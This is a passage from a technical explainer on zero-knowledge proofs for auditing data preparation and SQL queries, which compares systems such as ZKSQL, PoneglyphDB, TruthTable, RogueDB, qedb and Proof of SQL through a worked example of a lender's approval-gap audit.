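The evaluation would reveal something about the data, so the prover adds a secret random number, the mask, and commits to it beforehand. A dishonest prover might choose a mask that cancels out the difference between two tables. To prevent this, the verifier multiplies the table's polynomial by a second random number, which the prover learns only after committing to the mask.

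Lycklama and colleagues measured how much each method adds to proving time. Four of their tests ran a model with committed weights, and another proved an age check on a web page with a committed transcript.

| Computation | Committed data | Proof without commitment | SHA-256 | Poseidon | LegoSNARK | Artemis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition | 8,000 weights | 2.89 s | 26.6× | 18.5× | 1.05× | 1.07× |
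| ResNet-18, an image model | 280,000 weights | 55.3 s | 20.9× | 3.79× | 1.03× | 1.04× |
| VGG-16, an image model | 15 million weights | 459 s | Out of memory | 11.7× | 1.04× | 1.05× |
| GPT-2, a language model | 81 million weights | 3,964 s | Out of memory | Out of memory | 1.04× | 1.08× |
| Age check | 64 KiB of text | 0.47 s | 151× | 17.1× | 1.02× | 1.21× |

For GPT-2, Poseidon needed more than the 4 terabytes of memory on the largest machine available, while Artemis added about five minutes to a proof that already took over an hour. In the age check, SHA-256 raised the proving time from half a second to 71 seconds. The age check is probably a better guide to data preparation than GPT-2, since filtering or rescaling a table also involves little computation for each committed value.

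Unlike LegoSNARK, Artemis also works without a trusted setup, but this can make verification slower. In that setting, Artemis added 14% to the proving time for GPT-2 and raised verification time from 8.5 to 35.2 seconds. Artemis can work with a hash-based proof system, but the outside commitments in the experiments relied on elliptic curves, so attacks on those curves would still threaten the chain.

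### Leaks from repeated use

A chain uses most commitments at least twice, and auditors may ask hundreds of questions about the same table. Each proof that reveals an evaluation of the table's polynomial gives outsiders one equation about the private values. Outsiders could recover a whole table of 10,000 values from 10,000 evaluations at different points. An outsider who already knew all the values but one could find the last from a single evaluation.

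Lycklama and colleagues found this weakness in several systems. One of them, Icefish, lets a biobank commit to people's genomic data for use in many studies, and enough proofs could let someone reconstruct the whole dataset. *Sable*, a system for proving language model outputs, has a similar limit. Its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and *Sable* (2026) estimates that repeated proofs would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses.

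One remedy is to replace the commitment before it leaks too much. FlashProve, the system in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), replaces its commitment regularly. Each replacement needs a proof that the new commitment holds the same weights as the old one, or the provider could change the model during the replacement. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, instead describes a commitment that doesn't need replacing, because the proofs open it without revealing the opened values. Artemis's mask serves the same purpose.

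### When two proofs store the same data differently

One program's output may be formatted differently from the next program's input, even when both describe the same records. A commitment fixes exact values in an exact order, so any difference in format breaks the chain.

Row order is the simplest case. The lender might store applications by date but train on them in random order, which gives a different commitment. It can prove that one table is a reordering of the other by choosing a random γ after both tables are fixed and checking that

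(γ − x1)(γ − x2)…(γ − xn) = (γ − y1)(γ − y2)…(γ − yn).

Here, each x or y stands for a whole row, which the circuit first compresses into one number using another random value. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the products match if the rows were only reordered. If the lender removed, duplicated or altered a row, the products would almost certainly differ.

Two programs may also encode the same number differently. One might store an income in dollars and the other in cents. Two proof systems may also use different fields. For example, −1 is 12 when p is 13, but 16 when p is 17. A proof that joins the two systems has to convert the numbers and check their ranges, so that no value wraps around in only one of the fields.

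Rounding is harder to deal with because it changes the model. Suppose a proof of training stores weights in steps of 1/1024 and a proof of inference uses steps of 1/256. A weight of 0.333 becomes 341 in the first format and 85 in the second. The prover can show that 341 = 4 · 85 + 1 and that the remainder is small enough for correct rounding, but it would have to do this for every weight. The rounded model might still produce a different decision for an applicant close to the cutoff.

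Scaramuzza and colleagues estimate that rounding in modern tools causes a relative error of up to one part in a thousand. They advise companies to check that this error is below the threshold that matters to the regulator, or to prove a separate limit on it. Song's FlashProve-Next avoids the need for a rounded copy by proving responses from models that run in their usual floating-point formats.

### Recursive proofs

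A long chain can leave the verifier with many proofs to store and check. Training a model, for example, may take thousands of steps. A recursive proof solves this by treating the verification of an earlier proof as one more computation to prove. The proof for stage 3 then shows that the verifier would have accepted the proof for stages 1 and 2, and that stage 3 ran correctly on their output, so the verifier checks only this last proof.

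Kaizen, a system that Balan and colleagues review, uses recursion to join the steps of neural-network training. Other systems divide a single run of a model in a similar way. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, proves each layer of a language model separately, and the output of one layer is the input to the next.

Recursion adds work for the prover, which must turn the verifier's check into a circuit. If checking a proof takes 35 seconds on a processor, as with GPT-2 above, proving that check would take a lot of computation. *ZKTorch* (2025) uses a related method called accumulation, which combines many small proofs so that the verifier can do the slow part of the check once.

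Combining proofs can also protect privacy. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) developed proofs that a hidden model reaches a stated score on a benchmark. If the company sends a separate proof for each test record, the verifier sees every answer the model gave. The company can instead use another circuit to check all the proofs and publish only the score. The same method could hide C1 and C2 in the lender's chain, but the auditor might want the lender to publish them, since C1 is needed to identify the prepared table in later questions.

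### The program must be public

The three checks at the start of this section refer to a stated program, and the verifier has to know exactly which one. A circuit's equations identify its computation. For ordinary software, a zkVM uses an identifier derived from the compiled program.

The program's settings matter just as much. If the lender keeps only applications with a completeness score above a private cutoff, it could try many cutoffs and choose the one that gives the smallest gap. The proof would show only that some cutoff produces the committed table. Cutoffs, date ranges and random seeds should therefore be part of the public statement. A value calculated from the data, such as the average income used to fill blanks, can stay private if the proof covers the calculation.

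Scaramuzza and colleagues hash the compiled circuit, the weights, the lookup tables and the calibration data together, and every proof must refer to that hash. If the company changes any of them, its earlier proofs no longer apply. Even a routine software update requires new proofs, but the company can't quietly change a setting between two audits.

Publishing the program may reveal a trade secret. For example, a proof of training discloses the training method, because anyone checking the proof needs to know the computation. Balan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check such proofs in private and issue a certificate. The public would then have to trust the regulator's check instead of repeating it.

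### The commitment must come before the question

Suppose an auditor asks on March 1 for the approval gap in last year's applications, and the lender hasn't published a commitment. The lender can search for a set of rows with a small gap, commit to it on March 2 and build a valid chain from it. If it had committed in January, it would have had to guess the auditor's question to choose rows this way.

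*ZKBoost* defines commit-and-prove so that the verifier must receive a receipt for the commitment before the prover can make statements about the data. Allen and colleagues point out that ZKAUDIT follows the same order.

The lender could backdate its own commitment, so somebody else has to record when it arrived. The lender might also register two commitments in January, one for 1,000 applications and one for 875, and later use whichever suits the question. The register should therefore accept only one commitment for each period and purpose.

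The preparation rule needs an early date too, so that the lender can't pick the most flattering one. A safer schedule would look like this:

| Time | Step | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test period | The lender registers the preparation program and the commitment to the model | Choosing a rule or model to suit the test records |
| Every day of the period | The lender registers a commitment to the day's applications | Changing the records once the question is known |
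| After the period | The auditor states the question and draws any random numbers for sampling | Preparing the data for a known question or sample |
| After that | The lender supplies the chain of proofs | Using different data at different stages |

Daily commitments also leave less time for removing unwelcome records. If the lender has to register each application before it makes a decision, it can't wait for the results and then delete the rejections. To know which applications to leave out, it would have to run the model in secret before registering them.

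## How can a SQL query be proved correct without showing the table?

For many audit questions, the program that a proof has to cover is a database query. SQL is the standard language for such queries. To find out how the lender treated two groups of applicants in 2025, an auditor might send this:

```
SELECT applicant_group, decision, COUNT(*)
FROM applications
WHERE year = 2025
GROUP BY applicant_group, decision
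```

The query selects the applications from 2025 and counts how many fall into each combination of group and decision. The lender publishes the counts and has to prove that they are correct without showing any rows.

In *ZKSQL*, Li, Weng and colleagues (2023) built what they believed was the first system for proving the answers to whatever queries a verifier chooses. They give the example of American universities, which report graduation rates and costs to the Department of Education but must keep student records confidential. In 2022 Columbia University fell several places in a national ranking after some of the statistics it had submitted turned out to be incorrect.

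### Checking the result instead of the work

A database breaks a query into operators. A filter keeps the rows that meet a condition, a sort puts rows in order, and a join combines matching rows from two tables. An aggregate counts rows or adds up their values, usually group by group, and a projection picks columns or calculates new ones.

Writing every step of every operator as a circuit is a straightforward way to prove a query, but it is very slow. For example, the comparisons in ordinary sorting software depend on the data, while a circuit needs a fixed pattern of comparisons that works for any data. One common pattern, bitonic sort, makes about 4.5 million comparisons for 65,536 rows.

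Li and colleagues' key idea is to prove that the table was sorted correctly without proving how the lender sorted it. The lender can sort it with ordinary software, commit to the result, and prove that the result has the same rows as the input and that each row is in order with the next. For 65,536 rows, this takes 65,535 comparisons and a single test that the rows are the same, which takes little computation.

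ZKSQL works through a query one operator at a time. The lender commits to each operator's output, which becomes the next operator's input, so the auditor never sees the intermediate tables. The lender then publishes the answer and proves that it equals the last committed table.

The commitments work differently from a published Merkle root. Before the first query, the two parties run a protocol that gives each of them a number for every bit of the database. For a bit d, the lender receives m, and the auditor receives k and a secret key Δ that is the same for every bit, such that

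m = k + d · Δ.

To pass off a 0 as a 1, the lender would have to change m by exactly Δ. It doesn't know Δ and has one chance in 2^128 of guessing it. The auditor can't work out d, because k is random and the auditor never sees m. The same setup works for any number of queries about the same data. But only the auditor who holds k and Δ can check the proofs, so a court or a journalist could not check them later. Gu and colleagues point out that the Fiat–Shamir method generally can't turn proofs of this type into files that anyone can verify. Their PoneglyphDB produces such files directly.

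### Checking for the same rows by hand

ZKSQL's test for identical rows treats a table as a multiset, a collection in which order doesn't matter but repeats do. A lender can use the same product test to prove that it only reordered its applications between two stages.

Suppose the lender sorts 5, 2, 9 into 2, 5, 9, with all arithmetic done in a field of 101 elements. After the lender commits to both lists, the auditor picks a random challenge, say 7. The test subtracts 7 from every entry and multiplies the results within each list.

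| List | After subtracting 7 | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Input: 5, 2, 9 | −2, −5, 2 | 20 |
| Honest output: 2, 5, 9 | −5, −2, 2 | 20 |
| Forged output: 2, 5, 8 | −5, −2, 1 | 10 |

The lender proves that the two products are equal without revealing either of them, so the forged list fails.

With an unknown X in place of 7, each product is a polynomial whose degree is the number of rows, n. Lists with the same entries give the same polynomial, and lists with different entries give different polynomials, which agree at no more than n points. If the field has |F| elements, a forged list therefore passes with a probability of at most

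n / |F|.

In the example, this is 3/101, or about 3%. The forged list would in fact pass for only two challenges, 2 and 5, because both products are then zero. ZKSQL uses a field with 2^128 elements, so the chance for a table of 60,000 rows is below one in 10^33.

A real row has many columns, so ZKSQL combines each row into a single number. It cuts the row into 128-bit blocks, multiplies each block by a random number from the auditor, and adds the results. Testing each column separately would not catch a lender who swapped the decisions of an approved applicant in group A and a declined applicant in group B, because every column would still contain the same values.

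### Filters, sorts and counts

The new approach doesn't help with filters, because the circuit still has to test every row. The lender can't delete the rows that fail, since the auditor would then learn how many there were. Instead, every row has an extra bit that can mark it as a dummy, and later operators ignore dummies. A filter is correct if each output row is real exactly when the input row was real and meets the filter's condition. This rule stops the lender from keeping an approved application from 2019 or marking an unwelcome application from 2025 as a dummy.

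For a sort, the test for identical rows prevents the lender from dropping, adding or altering rows, and the comparisons between neighbors prevent a wrong order. The order matters even if the auditor doesn't need it, because other operators depend on it.

Grouping is one of them. Once the table is sorted by group and decision, all the declined applicants in group B are next to each other. The circuit goes down the table with a running count, starts again whenever the group or the decision changes, and keeps only the last row of each pile as a real row. Several conditions have to hold together:

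| Condition | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The sorted table has the same rows as the input | Dropping declined applicants |
| The rows are in order | Scattering a pile so that it gets several partial counts |
| The count restarts exactly where the pile changes | Merging two piles, or restarting halfway through one |
| Every real row adds one, and every dummy adds nothing | Inflating or shrinking a count |
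| Exactly the last row of each pile stays real | Reporting a partial count or leaving out a pile |

A sum works the same way, except that each row adds its own value instead of 1. An average needs a sum, a count and a proof that the division is correct.

### The same operators as equations in a grid

PoneglyphDB proves the same operators correct with a grid of equations over a large prime field. Gu and colleagues build these proofs mainly from lookups and from permutation checks, which show that two columns differ only in order.

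A filter has to prove whether a value x is below a cutoff t. The prover supplies a bit c, which is 1 if x is below t and 0 if not, and uses byte lookups to prove that

0 ≤ (x − t) + c · u < u,

where u is a public number larger than any value in the data. Suppose the cutoff is 2020 and u is 10,000. For a loan from 2018, c = 1 gives 9,998, which is in range, while c = 0 gives −2, which wraps around to a huge number and fails. For a loan from 2022, c = 0 gives 2 and passes, while c = 1 gives 10,002 and fails. Only one value of the bit works for each row, so the prover has no choice about which rows to keep.

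The product test needs some adjustment. Multiplying 60,000 factors in one equation would give it an impractical degree of 60,000, so PoneglyphDB adds a column Z that builds up the ratio of the two products row by row. Z starts at 1, and each row must satisfy

Z_next · (input − 7) = Z · (output − 7)

when the challenge is 7, as before. If the two columns contain the same values, Z returns to 1 at the end.

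| Row | Input | Honest output | Z afterwards | Forged output | Z afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 53 | 2 | 53 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 51 |

The 53 is 5 divided by 2 in the field of 101 elements, since 2 · 53 = 106, which equals 5 modulo 101. With the forged output, Z ends at 51 instead of 1, so the proof fails.

To find the edges of groups, the circuit has to test whether two neighboring values v and w are equal. The prover supplies a helper value q, and the circuit requires

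b = 1 − (v − w) · q and b · (v − w) = 0.

If the values are equal, b is 1 whatever q is. If they are 5 and 2, their difference is 3, so the second equation forces b to be 0. The prover must then supply q = 34, because 3 · 34 = 102, which wraps to 1. The same test would work for the auditor's condition that the year equals 2025.

Gu and colleagues illustrate a grouped sum with four rows. The groups are 1, 3, 2 and 1, and the values to add are 2, 6, 8 and 10. After sorting, the grid looks like this:

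| Group | Value | Starts a group | Ends a group | Running sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The smallest and largest values of a column need no running total, because they are the first and last entries after sorting.

### Can a join lose a match?

Joins are harder to get right. Suppose the lender keeps its applicants in one table and their applications in another.

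| Applicant | Group |
|---|---|
| 1 | A |
| 2 | B |
| 3 | B |

| Application | Applicant | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | Approved |
| x | 2 | Approved |
| y | 2 | Declined |
| z | 9 | Declined |

The applicant number is a primary key in the table of applicants, where each number appears once, and a foreign key in the table of applications, where it can repeat. Joining the tables on this number gives three rows, which pair w with applicant 1, and x and y with applicant 2. Applicant 3 has no application, and the number 9 is not in the table of applicants, so neither appears in the result.

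In ZKSQL, the lender computes the join with ordinary software and then proves three things about it:

1. The two applicant numbers in every joined row are equal. This prevents the lender from attaching y to applicant 1, which would move a rejection from group B to group A.
2. For each input table, the rows that found a match and the rows that did not make up the original table. This prevents invented rows.
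3. No applicant number appears among the unmatched rows of both tables. This is meant to prevent omissions.

To prove that two lists share no value, the lender merges them into one sorted list and proves that each entry is larger than the one before. A shared value would appear twice in a row, and the second copy would not be larger than the first.

If the lender leaves out both x and y, the third check fails because applicant 2 and two applications with the number 2 are all unmatched. But the lender would rather leave out only y, the rejection, because that raises Group B's approval rate from 50% to 100%.

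| Check | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers in each joined row | 1 = 1, 2 = 2 | Passes |
| Applicants, matched and unmatched | 1, 2 and 3 | Passes |
| Applications, matched and unmatched | w, x and y, z | Passes |
| Numbers shared by the unmatched rows | 3 against 2, 9 | None, so it passes |

The protocol as published therefore fails to detect the omission. Application y counts as unmatched, but applicant 2 does not, because x still matches. In *ZKSQL*, a later talk on the system, Li (2025) says the third check is what guarantees that the result has all its output rows, but this is not true if a key loses some of its matches and keeps others. The published description also does not specify how to count applicant 2, who appears twice in the honest result but once in the original table. The table above counts each applicant once.

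Comparing the unmatched applications with the full table of applicants would solve this. The unmatched applications have the numbers 2 and 9, and the table of applicants contains 2, so the lender could not hide y. Comparing the unmatched applicants with all the applications wouldn't help, because the only unmatched applicant has the number 3, and no application has that number.

Gu and colleagues use both comparisons for joins in general. For a join between a primary key and a foreign key, they mention only the comparison of unmatched primary keys with all foreign keys, which misses y. But their correctness argument and constraint count include both comparisons, so the circuit may well include both too. Two unmatched applications from the same unknown applicant would break the strictly rising order even if the lender had done nothing wrong, so the prover first removes repeated values and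 uses a lookup to show that each value still appears at least once.

Even together, the two comparisons can miss an omission when a key repeats in both tables. Suppose the lender joins applications to loan officers by branch, and branch 5 has two applications and two officers. The join should contain four pairs for that branch. If the lender leaves one out, both applications and both officers still appear in other pairs, so there are no unmatched rows to compare.

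Gu and colleagues write that the prover compares the contributing rows pair by pair. This would reveal the gap if the circuit enforces every comparison, but they don't state a constraint on the number of pairs. A circuit could prove that each key has as many distinct joined rows as the product of its counts in the two tables, here 2 · 2 = 4. The rows must be distinct, or the lender could repeat one pair in place of another. For more complex conditions, Li and colleagues mention forming every possible pair of rows and then filtering them. This method can't leave out a pair, but two tables of 1,000 rows produce a million pairs.

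None of these omissions requires breaking the cryptography, because a proof system enforces only the equations its designers wrote, and a verifier accepts any result that satisfies them. Someone on the auditor's side has to read the join circuit and test it with a result that leaves out a match before relying on a claim that the result is complete.

### Dummy rows

Dummy rows stop the sizes of intermediate tables from revealing private information. If an auditor asks for the average income of declined applicants over 70 in one town, the answer is a single number, but a filter that deleted the non-matching rows would also reveal how many such applicants there were. *VerfGraph* (2026), which proves queries on networks of linked records, also produces intermediate results whose sizes depend on private data.

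ZKSQL therefore fills every intermediate table up to the largest size it could have:

| Operator | Size of the padded output |
|---|---|
| Filter, sort or grouping | Same as the input |
| Join of a primary key and a foreign key | Same as the table with the foreign key |
| Any other join | Product of the two table sizes |

PoneglyphDB uses the same method. In ZKSQL, the auditor still learns the names and types of the columns, the number of rows in each original table, the query, the order of the operators and the answer.

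Padding can add a lot of computation, so ZKSQL lets the two parties agree on a public limit for the output of a filter. The system sorts the dummy rows to the end and deletes everything beyond the limit. If 1,000 rows qualify and the limit is 900, this deletes 100 real rows, and the steps that Li and colleagues describe don't include a check that would detect this. A lender could propose a limit that is slightly too low and sort the rows so that the unwelcome ones are deleted. Requiring a proof that the first deleted row is a dummy would prevent this, because the dummies come last and every row after it must be one too.

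### ZKSQL's own tests

Li and colleagues tested six queries from TPC-H, a standard benchmark that imitates the records of a wholesale business in eight tables. The largest table had 60,000 rows. They replaced decimals with 64-bit integers, because proving decimal operations would have dominated the results, and they left a text search out of query Q9. The prover and the verifier each ran on a rented machine with 128 gigabytes of memory.

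| Query | Ordinary database | Circuits only | Slowdown | Cost with circuits only | Cost with ZKSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.05 s | 777 s | 15,540× | $0.22 | $0.10 |
| Q3 | 0.02 s | 24,130 s | 1,206,500× | $6.77 | $0.04 |
| Q5 | 0.03 s | 38,106 s | 1,270,200× | $10.69 | $0.10 |
| Q8 | 0.01 s | 32,040 s | 3,204,000× | $8.99 | $0.14 |
| Q9 | 0.13 s | 43,562 s | 335,092× | $12.22 | $0.42 |
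| Q18 | 0.05 s | 126,168 s | 2,523,360× | $35.39 | $0.09 |

Proving properties of the results instead of using circuits alone cut the time for Q18 from 35 hours to about five minutes, a 410-fold speedup. Q18 joins four tables and groups rows twice, so it has many sorts and joins to speed up. Q1 became only about twice as fast because it has two sorts and spends most of its time on operations that ZKSQL still proves row by row.

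The paper reports a gain of at least two orders of magnitude on every query except Q1, but the costs, which are proportional to running time, suggest smaller gains on Q8 (about 64 times) and Q9 (about 29 times). A proof that took half a day with circuits alone still took only minutes with ZKSQL, though that was thousands of times slower than running the query without a proof.

Committing to all eight tables took about 18 seconds, and the parties had to do this only once. In Q3, the two joins took 57% of the time, one calculation of revenue took almost a third, and the filters took 3%. The lender's count needs no join or multiplication, so it should be one of the faster queries to prove for its size.

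When Li and colleagues doubled the size of the tables, the running time roughly doubled for every query except Q9, where it tripled. ZKSQL needs a live connection between the two parties, but the connection doesn't have to be fast. At 5 megabits per second, the queries took about twice as long as at 12.5 gigabits.

To measure how much time padding adds, they also ran a version that cut each intermediate table to its true size, which revealed that size. Padding made Q8 12 times slower and Q18 10.5 times slower, but made little difference to Q1 or Q9. Q9 has several joins, but no filters come before them, so almost every row has a match and little padding is needed. If the auditor is allowed to know the intermediate sizes, giving up this part of the secrecy could therefore save a lot of time on some queries.

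The order of the operators also affects how much work the proof takes. ZKSQL drops unneeded columns early and merges filters. *TruthTable* (Namboothiry, Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that looks for the plan that is fastest to prove, which may not be the fastest to run.

### What the answer gives away

A curious client may be able to learn the table's contents from the query's answer alone. As Gu and colleagues note, the query "SELECT \* FROM T" returns the whole table T, and the proof would only confirm that the client's copy is accurate.

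Answers that are harmless individually can also reveal information about a person when combined. Suppose the lender commits to its records and proves the grouped count every evening. If only one person from group B applies on a Tuesday, the difference between Monday's and Tuesday's counts shows whether the lender approved that person. Gu and colleagues also warn that when records are correlated, for example because members of a group share certain features, an answer can reveal something about people whose records the query didn't return.

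The standard defense is differential privacy, which adds random noise to an answer so that one person's record has little effect on what an observer can conclude. The amount of noise depends on how much one record can change the answer. *DP4SQL* (2026) explains that in a grouped count, adding or deleting a record changes the count of one group by at most one, but replacing a record can lower one group's count and raise another's.

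PoneglyphDB doesn't include differential privacy, and Gu and colleagues expect that adding it would make the circuits larger. In an audit, the lender would also have to prove that it drew the noise honestly, because otherwise it could choose noise that narrowed the gap between the groups.

Gu and colleagues also suggest that the data owner should screen queries and refuse those that would reveal too much. This works for a hospital that shares statistics with researchers, but a lender under audit could cite privacy to refuse awkward queries. The auditor and the lender should therefore agree on the permitted queries in advance, or let a third party decide.

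### Running the lender's grouped count

The auditor can now send the query from the start of this section. Suppose the lender's committed table contains the 1,000 applications from 2025 and 200 from 2024, for a total of 1,200 rows.

| Step | Rows in the table | Real rows, known only to the lender | What the lender proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1,200 | 1,200 | The rows match the commitment |
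| Filter | 1,200 | 1,000 | A row is real exactly when its year is 2025 |
| Sort | 1,200 | 1,000 | The rows are the same, in order of group and decision |
| Count | 1,200 | 4 | Each count restarts and ends where its pile does |
| Answer | 4 | 4 | The published counts equal the real rows |

The answer is 300 approved and 200 declined in group A, and 200 approved and 300 declined in group B, which gives the true gap in approval rates of 20 percentage points.

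If the lender tries to leave out 125 declined applicants from group B, the checks on each operator catch it. Marking them as dummies violates the filter's condition, dropping them during the sort changes the product, and restarting the count partway through the group's rows fails the equality test. The answer is therefore complete, meaning that no qualifying row of the committed table is missing.

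The lender can still delete the 125 applicants before it commits to the table. The same five steps then pass verification, and the gap again shrinks to 6.7 points. This answer is also complete, because it includes every qualifying row of the committed table, but the lender's collection is incomplete, and no condition on the query's operators can reveal the relevant records it left out.

ZKSQL would show the auditor that the table has 1,075 rows, which the auditor might question. The lender can avoid this by changing the year on the 125 applications to 2024 instead of deleting them. The table then still has 1,200 rows, the filter correctly turns the 125 into dummies, and the published counts are the same as if they had been deleted.

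The four counts still reveal the suspicious total of 875. A query that returned only the approval rates would have hidden that total, so it is better to ask for counts wherever privacy allows.

Gu and colleagues address this problem by assuming that an auditor whom both sides trust reads the raw database, checks that it is authentic, and confirms that the published commitment matches it. The lender therefore has to show its records to at least one outsider, and that auditor would still need evidence from outside the database to know that 125 applications had the wrong year.

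## How fast are provable databases, and how much SQL do they cover?

The lender's table had only 1,200 rows, but a large bank may hold millions of applications. Researchers have tested provable databases on millions of rows since 2015. The early designs were meant for a company that rents storage from a cloud provider and wants to check the provider's answers about the company's own records, so they did not try to hide the data.

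### The first ten years

*IntegriDB*, from 2015, uses set accumulators, which condense a set into one short value. Suppose the set is {2, 5} and a trusted setup has produced a secret number s. The accumulator is (2 + s)(5 + s), which is 40 if s is 3. To show that 5 belongs to the set, the server supplies the product of the other factors, which here is 2 + 3 = 5, and the client checks that 5 · (5 + 3) = 40. Real accumulators hide these products in points on an elliptic curve, so neither side needs to know s. A query for group B in 2025 becomes a statement about the intersection of two sets of row numbers, one for group B and one for 2025.

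IntegriDB could prove 12 of the 22 queries in TPC-H, the wholesale benchmark that the ZKSQL experiments also used. With 6 million rows in the largest table, the server took an hour and 47 minutes to prove one of these queries, after seven hours of setup. The client checked the proof in 232 milliseconds, and an update to the data took 150 milliseconds.

*vSQL* (Zhang, Genkin and colleagues, 2017) goes beyond this fixed set of queries and accepts any query that a programmer can write as a circuit of additions and multiplications. It relies on the sum-check protocol, which proves a total without the client having to add up the values. Suppose the server claims that the values 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. It treats them as a polynomial f with f(0,0) = 3, f(0,1) = 5, f(1,0) = 2 and f(1,1) = 7, in which neither variable has a power above one.

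1. The server adds up f over its second variable and sends the result, g(x) = 8 + x. The client checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The client picks a random x, say 4. Since g(4) = 12, the values f(4,0) and f(4,1) must add up to 12.
3. The server sends h(y) = f(4,y) = 14y − 1. The client checks that h(0) + h(1) = −1 + 13 = 12.
4. The client picks a random y, say 2. Since h(2) = 27, f(4,2) must be 27, and the server proves this one value against its commitment to the data.

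A server that claimed 18 would have to send a false g, such as 8 + 2x. This false g agrees with the true one only at x = 0, so unless the client happens to pick 0, the server must lie again in the next round, and its last lie conflicts with the commitment. The protocol takes only 20 rounds for a million values. Zhang and colleagues run it once for each layer of the circuit, working back from the answer to the data.

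On 6 million rows, proving queries with vSQL took 5 to 120 times less server work than with the SNARKs of the time. The fastest of those SNARKs also needed a separate setup for each query, which is inconvenient if the auditor hasn't yet decided what to ask. vSQL can also prove updates. The server returns a new commitment and proves that it commits to the old data with the requested change, so the client never has to download the table.

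ZKSQL added secrecy in 2023, and PoneglyphDB, published in 2025, combined secrecy with proofs that anyone can check later. Gu and colleagues tested PoneglyphDB on the six queries used to test ZKSQL, with two Intel Xeon processors and 192 gigabytes of memory. With 60,000 rows, the three queries for which they give exact figures took 161 to 313 seconds to prove and less than a second to check. Most of the six took about as long as in ZKSQL, and all needed much less memory. When they quadrupled the number of rows, the proving time for one query, Q1, rose from 180 seconds to 683. At that rate, a million rows would take about 47 minutes.

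### TruthTable plans for the proof

In June 2026 Namboothiry and colleagues reported a large improvement with their system, TruthTable. On a database of a million rows, it took 55 seconds on average to prove a TPC-H query. The average proof was 24 kB and took 32 milliseconds to check. TruthTable can prove 17 of the 22 TPC-H queries, more than any earlier system the researchers know of.

Part of the gain comes from how TruthTable represents tables. PoneglyphDB writes a whole query as one grid of equations and gives it to a general-purpose proof system. TruthTable encodes the tables as polynomials in a new way and proves each operator with a protocol designed for that encoding. In a talk on the system, Namboothiry and colleagues listed new protocols for showing that a column has no duplicates, that values are not zero, and that rows are in lexicographic order (sorted by one column, with ties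 sorted by the next). The lender's grouped count, for instance, needs a sort on two columns.

The other part is the planner, which picks the plan that should be fastest to prove. An ordinary planner often filters a table before a join so that the join has fewer rows to handle. In a padded proof such as ZKSQL's, the filtered table keeps its original length, so filtering early saves little. The optimizations in TruthTable's planner cut proving time by up to half.

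### RogueDB reads only the rows it needs

Most provable databases have to load the whole table into the proof, even if the auditor asks about a single day. *Rogue* (Pappas, Cai and Papadopoulos, 2026) avoids this with a lookup argument, a proof that certain rows come from a committed table. Earlier lookup arguments could also skip the rest of the table, but they needed a long preparation step, and in most of them the prover had to repeat that step for the whole table whenever a single record changed. Updating in Rogue takes time proportional to the number of changes.

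A lookup shows that the rows are genuine, but it doesn't show that none are missing. For that, the database needs an authenticated index, a sorted list with its own commitment that records where each row is. Suppose the auditor asks for all applications from March 3, and the index by date contains these entries:

| Place in index | Date | Row in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 611 | March 2 | 48 |
| 612 | March 3 | 7 |
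| 613 | March 3 | 1,150 |
| 614 | March 4 | 302 |

The prover looks up these four entries and rows 7 and 1,150. Because the index is sorted and the entries on either side of the two from March 3 have other dates, it can't contain a third application from that day. The lender would have to prove once that the index lists every row correctly and keep it correct after each update.

RogueDB, the database that Pappas and colleagues built on Rogue, proved various TPC-H queries 150 to 11,362 times faster than PoneglyphDB. The speedup may be much smaller in an audit. To measure the approval gap over a whole year, the prover has to read every application from that year, so an index only lets it skip the other years. The amount of work could also reveal how many rows matched, unless the lender pads the selection to a public limit. RogueDB's fast updates are more clearly useful, since they would suit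 a lender that registers a new commitment every day.

### qedb does without a general-purpose SNARK

*qedb* (Botta, Bottoni and colleagues, 2025) returned to the simpler tools of IntegriDB. A SNARK-based database translates each query into equations, and an auditor must trust a lot of complicated code to rely on it. qedb instead combines set accumulators with vector commitments, which fix a list of values and let the prover open chosen positions or prove sums over them. It needs less than a tenth as much code as systems built on general-purpose proofs. Less code matters for an audit because a circuit can easily omit a condition, as the join checks in the previous section showed.

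qedb's design has two layers. The upper layer describes how to prove a query assuming perfect commitments, and the lower layer supplies real ones. The main version uses bilinear pairings, operations on elliptic-curve points that let a verifier check products of hidden numbers. Botta and colleagues can replace these with lattice-based commitments, which should withstand quantum computers, without redesigning the upper layer. This may be the best argument for qedb, since elliptic curves are now in doubt.

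qedb's proofs are the same size for any number of rows. Its storage and preparation don't grow with the square of the number of columns, as one or the other did in earlier accumulator designs, and it supports more kinds of queries. Most of its designers work at the company Provably, whose co-founders said on the Zero Knowledge podcast that performance depends on the complexity of the query and not on the size of the dataset. The paper makes this claim only for proof size.

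### Proof of SQL, by its developer's account

Space and Time, a blockchain company, says financial institutions already use its prover, *Proof of SQL*. According to the company, the prover can use graphics processors to prove analytic queries on more than a million rows in under a second. Space and Time's *ZK-Proven SQL Queries* gives the time as under three seconds.

The company's benchmark consists of four short queries on randomly filled tables, such as selecting the rows where one column is zero. The system supports filters, grouping, sums, counts, addition, subtraction and multiplication. The company still lists joins as planned work, although one of the benchmark queries is a join. It warns that security audits of the code are under way.

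Proof of SQL commits to data as they arrive, so queries do not have to wait for this step. Its commitments are weighted sums, so adding rows takes little computation. If the commitment to two values is v1 · P1 + v2 · P2, where P1 and P2 are fixed points on a curve, a third value only adds v3 · P3. Changing a table's structure is less convenient. Space and Time's *Building Tamperproof Tables* advises users to experiment on an ordinary table first, create the provable table last, and number its versions. A regulator would have to record which version is authoritative.

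The company says its proofs reveal no sensitive data. In its standard workflow, however, the verifier receives new records, computes the commitment, and forwards the records to the database. That works well for public blockchain records, but a lender would not want to send every application to a verifier. The lender would have to compute the commitment itself, and the auditor would then need other evidence that the records are real.

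### The systems side by side

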